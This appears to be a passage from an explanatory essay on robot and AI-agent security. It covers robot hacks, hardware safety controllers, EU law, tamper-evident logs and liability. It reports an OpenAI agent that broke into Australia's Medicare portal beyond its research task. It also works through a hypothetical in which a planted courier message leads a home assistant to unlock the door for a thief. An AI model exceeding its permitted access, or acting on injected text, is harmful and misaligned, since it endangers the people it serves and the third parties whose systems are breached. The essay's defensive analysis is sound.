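DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company found the fault itself in late January, before two researchers reported it, and that updates have since fully resolved it. The company says it found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data, and attributes the activity it observed "primarily" to researchers. These claims rest on DJI's own investigation, and "primarily" leaves some activity unexplained. DroneXL reports that DJI told The Verge it had fixed the flaw, and that Azdoufal showed shortly afterward that thousands of vacuums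 were still exposed.

Yarbo's garden robots, which have blades for mowing lawns and can also blow leaves and clear snow, all had the same root password. Information Age reports that if an owner changed the password, the next update reset it. Makris got into the company's servers and, according to TechSpot, could control a robot using only its serial number. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) explains that he could also obtain owners' email addresses, locations and Wi-Fi passwords.

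Hollister (2026), a reporter, let Makris demonstrate the danger. In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, he describes lying on the ground as Makris, nearly 6,000 miles away, drove the 200-pound machine onto his chest. TechRadar reports that the findings forced Yarbo to patch its products, but warns that changing passwords can't fix the deeper design faults.

Hollister's test was staged, and none of the accounts of these four cases describes a criminal takeover. The cases show that strangers could have controlled the machines, and in Yarbo's case that someone could have been badly hurt. The absence of known crimes is only moderately reassuring, because although DJI could search its server records for intruders, a Bluetooth attack on a single robot might leave no trace outside the robot.

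More cases keep appearing. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (4 December 2026) covers Shark vacuums that could command one another and a military-style robot dog with an open administration panel. It rates the practical risk to most British households as small for now. Owners can reduce it by installing updates and keeping robots on a separate Wi-Fi network. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of a robot security company, advises owners of Unitree robots to disable Bluetooth, but he told IEEE Spectrum that they may have to hack their own robot to secure it.

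### A controller the agent can't overrule

Safety software cannot protect against an attacker who controls the computer it runs on. Laflamme says an intruder could disable collision detection on the G1, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

Engineers can instead put a small, separate controller between the main computer and the motors. The main computer, which runs the agent's software, requests a speed. The controller reads its own sensors, calculates the highest speed it will permit and applies the lower of the two:

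actual speed = min(requested speed, permitted speed)

If the wheels still turn too fast, the controller applies the brakes or cuts power to the motors. It can also limit how hard an arm pushes by capping the current to its motors, or stop a mower at the edge of the lawn.

The controller needs no internet connection or language model. It enforces its limits regardless of the intent behind an order, so persuasive messages don't help an attacker. Engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the agent because its program is short and it has few inputs. But it must be separate from the main computer. If that computer can rewrite the limits or install new software on the controller, an attacker with root access to the computer can also defeat the controller. A safer design requires a technician to connect a cable and turn a key on the robot before changing a limit.

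Lower speed reduces both the likelihood of a collision and the harm it causes. A moving robot's kinetic energy is mv²/2, where m is its mass and v is its speed. A 41-kilogram robot carries 82 joules at 2 metres per second and about 5 joules at 0.5 metres per second.

### How far away a robot has to start stopping

A robot keeps moving while its controller and brakes respond, so its stopping distance follows the same formula as the van's, vt + v²/(2a). With a delay (t) of half a second and braking (a) at 2 metres per second squared, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second (v) needs

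2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 2 metres

At 0.5 metres per second, the robot needs 0.25 + 0.0625, or about 0.31 metres, to stop. That is less than a sixth of the distance at a quarter of the speed. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the faster robot needs 3 metres.

A controller can use a distance rule to slow the robot as it approaches someone. Suppose it permits one metre per second for each metre beyond a margin of half a metre:

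permitted speed = (distance − 0.5) per second

When a person is 1.5 metres away, the robot may travel at 1 metre per second. At 0.7 metres it may travel at 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres or less it must stand still.

Combining the two formulas shows that the distance rule is safe only up to 2 metres per second. When a person is 1.5 metres away, the rule permits 1 metre per second, and the robot stops in 0.75 metres, leaving 0.75 metres between them. At 2.5 metres, the rule permits 2 metres per second, and the robot stops exactly at the margin. At 3.5 metres, it permits 3 metres per second, but the robot would need 3.75 metres to stop. The controller therefore needs a fixed top speed of 2 metres per second in addition to the distance rule.

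The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. Stopping from 1 metre per second takes one second, and in that time someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers more than the 1.5-metre gap. The controller can brake earlier to allow for this, or it can limit force so that contact does little harm.

Each of these limits makes devices somewhat less useful. A robot capped at half a metre per second takes four times as long to cross a warehouse as one that travels at two metres per second. If a child sat down beside the dishwasher, the distance rule would stop the repair until she moved, so the firm would probably have to rely on force limits for close work.

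### Where physical limits fail

The distance rule works only if the measured distance is correct. If a person is 0.7 metres away and a falsified sensor reports 2.5, the controller permits 2 metres per second instead of 0.2, and the robot can't stop in time. A bumper that cuts the motors doesn't rely on that reading, but it responds only after the robot has touched somebody.

Speed and force limits don't prevent harm that requires neither speed nor force. A hijacked repair robot could slowly and gently turn on a gas burner or unlock the back door, or it could stand still and film. Azdoufal's access to the cameras on strangers' vacuums would have been just as intrusive if the vacuums couldn't move.

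Such harms call for limits on particular actions, built into devices the robot doesn't control. Examples include the front-door lock that admits visitors only during the booked hour and a gas valve that a person has to open by hand. The firm could also fit a shutter that covers the robot's camera unless the robot is near the dishwasher. These measures are simple, but somebody has to anticipate each harm, and a general-purpose robot can do more kinds of harm than anyone can list.

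Stopping some machines is itself dangerous. A drone that loses power 20 metres up hits the ground at about 70 kilometres an hour. A two-legged robot may topple onto someone if its motors go limp, and an arm that lets go of a pan of boiling water can scald. Engineers therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

For a drone, the safe response is usually a controlled landing, which needs working motors, sensors and flight software. The protective controller must therefore be able to fly the drone, which makes it larger and harder to test than one that only cuts power. Landing can also be the wrong choice over a motorway or a crowd, and a thief who can trigger a landing can collect the drone.

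INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78306* (2026) describes DJI drones that accept certain Bluetooth commands without authentication. An attacker within range could change a drone's Wi-Fi password, join its network and possibly send flight commands.

### Emergency stops and the law

An emergency stop lets a person override a machine's other controls, if it works independently of the main computer. TechSpot reports that Makris could restart a Yarbo robot even after its owner activated the emergency shutdown. Such a remote restart is hard to reconcile with the EU's Machinery Directive, which requires a stop command to remain in force until someone deliberately releases the stop device, and says that releasing it must not restart the machine.

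However reliable a stop button is, someone has to press it. The householder is at work during the repair, so automatic limits have to contain the robot in her kitchen.

EU law is in the middle of a change from rules about accidents to rules that also cover attackers.

| EU rule | Main demands on makers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) | Safe control systems and, for most machines, emergency stops | Until 19 January 2027 |
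| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | The same, plus control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious attacks and protection for safety software | From 20 January 2027 |
| Radio Equipment Directive, cybersecurity requirements | Connected devices that protect networks and personal data | Since 1 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847), reporting duties | An early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | Since 11 September 2026 |
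| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | No known exploitable flaws at sale, secure default settings, access control and security updates | From 11 December 2027 |

According to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, the Romo vacuum gained several security certificates in 2025, including one under EN 18031, the standard that supports the radio equipment rules. Those rules cover the device, but the fault that exposed 7,000 homes was on DJI's servers. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers a maker's remote services if the product can't perform one of its functions without them.

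The reporting duty applies only when a malicious attacker has used a flaw, so a maker that learns of one only from a researcher such as Laflamme doesn't have to report it within 24 hours. From December 2027, though, makers will have to fix known flaws without delay. Unitree said in 2025 that a fix might take years, an answer that would then be hard to defend for a robot on sale in the EU.

The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The new edition covers limiting a robot's speed according to its distance from people and limiting its force on contact. It also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. It doesn't apply to a robot in a private kitchen. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, but predates robots controlled by language models. Both standards are voluntary, but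 manufacturers usually show that a product meets EU law by following standards the EU has formally recognised.

The new rules will reach homes slowly. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply to products that makers put on the EU market on or after 11 December 2027, and to older products only if they are substantially modified. A robot sold before then could keep its shared factory key for as long as it works.

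## Tracing an action to those responsible

Suppose the householder's assistant receives the message about a courier with a spare part while the robot is mending her dishwasher. The assistant opens the front door at 10:30, and the courier leaves with the householder's laptop. The lock, the token and the robot all worked as designed. To find out who should pay for the laptop, an investigator needs to answer five questions.

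| Question | Evidence | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The token or key that the lock accepted | The lock's maker |
| On whose authority? | The chain of grants behind that token | The lock's maker, which issued the tokens |
| On what input? | The message about the courier, and whatever text it came from | The assistant's provider, the repair firm and the parts supplier |
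| With which software? | The versions of the model, standing prompt and program in use at 10:30 | The assistant's provider and the company that hosts its model |
| Through which device? | The lock's serial number and the record of its motor | The lock |

To an investigator who has only the lock's records, the householder seems to have let the courier in herself, because her assistant used authority she had given it. The message shows that the request came from the repair firm's agent. The firm's records may show that its agent copied the request from the supplier.

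### A log that exposes changes

Whoever controls an ordinary log file can edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable, because each entry includes the hash of the one before. If eₙ is the text of entry n, its hash is

hₙ = H(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the items, as before. The agent also signs each entry. The assistant's log might contain these three:

1. Received a message from the repair firm's agent.
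2. Asked the lock to open at 10:30.
3. Received the lock's confirmation.

Suppose the assistant's provider later changes the time in entry 2 from 10:30 to 10:05, when the robot arrived, so that the opening looks like part of the repair. The hash of entry 2 then no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. The provider could correct entry 3, but that would change the hash of entry 3, so it would have to correct every later entry as well. It would also need the agent's private key to sign each altered entry again.

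In InterSAGE, a design by Zou and colleagues, each entry in the audit log records the agent, the type of action (a tool call, delegation, message or payment), its parameters and result, the session and the time. The kernel, the component that holds the agent's key, signs each entry, so an attacker who hijacks the language model can't rewrite the record of what the agent did before the attack.

A second InterSAGE record, which tracks the use of language models, lists the model, its version and the chain of agents through which authority passed. Both records contain the session number, so an investigator can combine them to identify the agent, the authority and much of the software. But the design doesn't require an agent to keep all the text its model received before acting, and that text is the most important evidence in the burglary.

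### What a valid log can't prove

A valid log may be incomplete. If the provider deletes entries 2 and 3, entry 1 is still a correctly signed chain. Zou and colleagues suggest periodically submitting the latest hash to a public timestamping service. If the provider does this every hour, it can't secretly remove older entries, but it can still delete up to an hour of recent ones. The timestamp also doesn't reveal actions that the assistant never logged. The investigator could find those by comparing the assistant's log with the lock's.

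A signature also can't show that the key wasn't stolen. Zou and colleagues argue that an agent could deny a signed action only by claiming that somebody had compromised the kernel. Their security analysis assumes that the kernel hasn't been compromised, but the two sides in a lawsuit may disagree about that.

Finally, the log records what the agent did, but not why. The assistant's own explanation is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice. An investigator can test the cause by running the case again with and without the line about the courier, but only if the provider has kept the full input and the same version of the model. If the assistant asks to open the door in 90 of 100 runs with the line and in one of 100 without it, that is strong evidence that the line caused the request.

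### Joining several companies' logs

No single company in the example can answer all five questions. The lock's maker has no copy of the message, and the repair firm can't tell whether the door opened. Their clocks may also show different times. If the lock's clock is two minutes slow, the door will seem to have opened before the assistant asked.

Companies can match entries across their logs without relying on clocks. The repair firm's agent records the hash of each message it sends, and the assistant records the hash of each message it receives and returns a signed receipt. Matching hashes show that both logs describe the same message, and the receipt stops the assistant's provider from denying that the message arrived. All the companies would need to agree on a format, and the record would have a gap at any company that kept no log.

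Joining the logs could also reveal the householder's address, when she is out and what she buys. The repair firm might have to disclose its suppliers, prices and standing prompt, which competitors would like to see.

As a compromise, each company can keep its own text and share only hashes until a court or an agreed investigator asks for more. But a hash of a short entry is easy to reverse. A day has only 1,440 minutes, so anyone who knows the format can hash every possible opening time to find the match. Adding a long secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. It also lets the company delete an old message and its random number without breaking the chain, which makes it easier to comply with privacy law.

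Deleting text early protects privacy but destroys evidence. How long text should be kept depends on how long it takes to discover harm, which was months in the best-documented case so far.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency.

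OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent needed no account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

Services Australia didn't notice the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach by Australian dates. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 days, apparently because it counts from 18 June, the US date of the breach.

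The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts".

This case should have been easy to trace because OpenAI was the agent's developer, operator and principal. But only OpenAI had the records that connected the break-in to an agent and its task. If the portal had kept its own logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted its evidence more than three weeks before OpenAI documented the breach.

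Companies can currently choose whether to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only to "consider" making it mandatory. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further and promised mandatory reporting in legislation planned for 2027.

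HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This is sensible when only the company at fault knows about the breach, but it would be too generous if it also covered a company that had ignored earlier warnings.

### The Spanish breach notification

In September 2026 the Spanish data protection agency, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a personal data breach carried out by an AI agent. According to the agency, as reported in Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026), the agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then found flaws in the application that let it change personal data and open invoices.

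These facts come from the affected organisation's own notification, which the AEPD had not yet analysed. The agency cautioned that one notification doesn't establish a trend. It added that the attacker's use of a particular model doesn't mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider.

The AEPD describes a third party who used the agent as an instrument, whereas Biometric Update wrote that the agent "went rogue". The difference affects who is responsible. An agent that exceeds its instructions raises questions about its developer and operator, but a person who orders an attack through an agent is responsible for it, as with any other tool.

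In Spain the victim reported the attack, but the public account names neither the attacker nor the model. If the attacker used a hosted model, its provider may have his account details and prompts, and an investigator could compare them with the victim's logs. If he ran a model on his own computer, he may have the only copy of the prompts.

### Who may have to pay

An agent has no money, so the householder has to claim against a person or a company. The repair firm and the assistant's provider might argue that she should bear the loss because she chose to delegate, benefits from the service and was the only one who knew she wasn't expecting a courier. But she can't inspect the model, and holding users responsible for every mistake would force them to supervise the agents they use to save time.

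The Ninth Circuit's August ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant, described earlier, gives some support to holding users responsible, because the judges treated the user as the one accessing Amazon's computers. But they didn't decide who is liable when an agent does something its user didn't want.

The case is stronger against the operator, the company that runs an agent as part of its business. The repair firm decides which tools its agent has and which suppliers it accepts messages from, and employers are already liable for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work. The firm could reply that it bought the model from someone else and can't examine it.

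In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's words rather than an agent's actions.

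The main reason to hold the developer liable is that it is often the only party that can correct a weakness for all customers at once. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, and broad liability might drive out small developers while large ones absorb the cost. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

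Australia may add criminal liability. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. The offence's scope would depend largely on the meaning of "reasonable". HeadTopics reports that police have not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody formally reported a crime. It also reports that the agent broke no current law, though no court has considered the question.

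In the burglary, the lock's maker has a good defence because the lock correctly accepted a valid token. The maker's defence would be much weaker if a thief had opened the door with a factory key shared by every unit.

A new EU directive on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, affects both developers and device makers. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers reach over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones.

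A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A maker owes her the same amount even if a hacker's actions also contributed to the damage.

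These rules make logs more valuable to claimants, but a company must disclose only the evidence it has. If it kept no log, the presumption for complex cases may still help the claimant.

The directive would help the householder less than it seems. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover property used only for work, purely financial losses or invasion of privacy in itself. It refers to damaged or destroyed property, so a court might not apply it to a stolen laptop. It also covers products rather than services, so a claim that the repair firm was careless would depend on her contract and national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed common rules for fault-based claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

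### When the wrongdoer can't be found or can't pay

Tracing deters people only if they expect to be caught and to pay a penalty. Suppose a burglar gains $1,000 from a false courier message and would owe $10,000 if caught. If investigators trace 40% of such burglars and can collect from a fifth of those, his expected cost is 0.4 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $800, so the burglary is still profitable. An established repair firm that could always pay would face an expected cost of $4,000 for the same act.

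Better identification raises only the first of those chances. Biometric Update describes a proposal for agents to carry a credential that leads back to a verified person in a verified organisation. The proposal comes from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which manages a worldwide system of standard identifiers for companies and accredits the organisations that issue them. The credential would help the householder work out whom to sue, but a verified company can still be abroad or have no money.

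A deposit gives a registry money it can seize without finding the burglar. The registry still needs evidence that his agent broke the rules, so deposits can't replace logs. If it can prove misconduct half the time, the deposit must exceed $2,000 for the burglar's expected loss to outweigh a gain of $1,000. An honest firm that deposits $2,000 loses about $100 a year in interest at 5%.

Insurance helps when an honest operator causes more harm than it can pay for. If one repair visit in 10,000 leads to a $5,000 claim, the average cost is 50 cents a visit before the insurer's expenses. Insurance can also make an operator less careful, since the insurer pays. Insurers limit this by leaving part of each loss with the operator, or by charging more if the operator keeps poor logs.

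Shared faults are harder to insure. The 50-cent figure works if claims arrive separately, but if one stolen key lets an attacker into 10,000 robots on the same day, the claims could reach $50 million. Some insurers are also wary of AI in general. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A firm's ordinary liability policy may therefore not cover its agent's mistakes.
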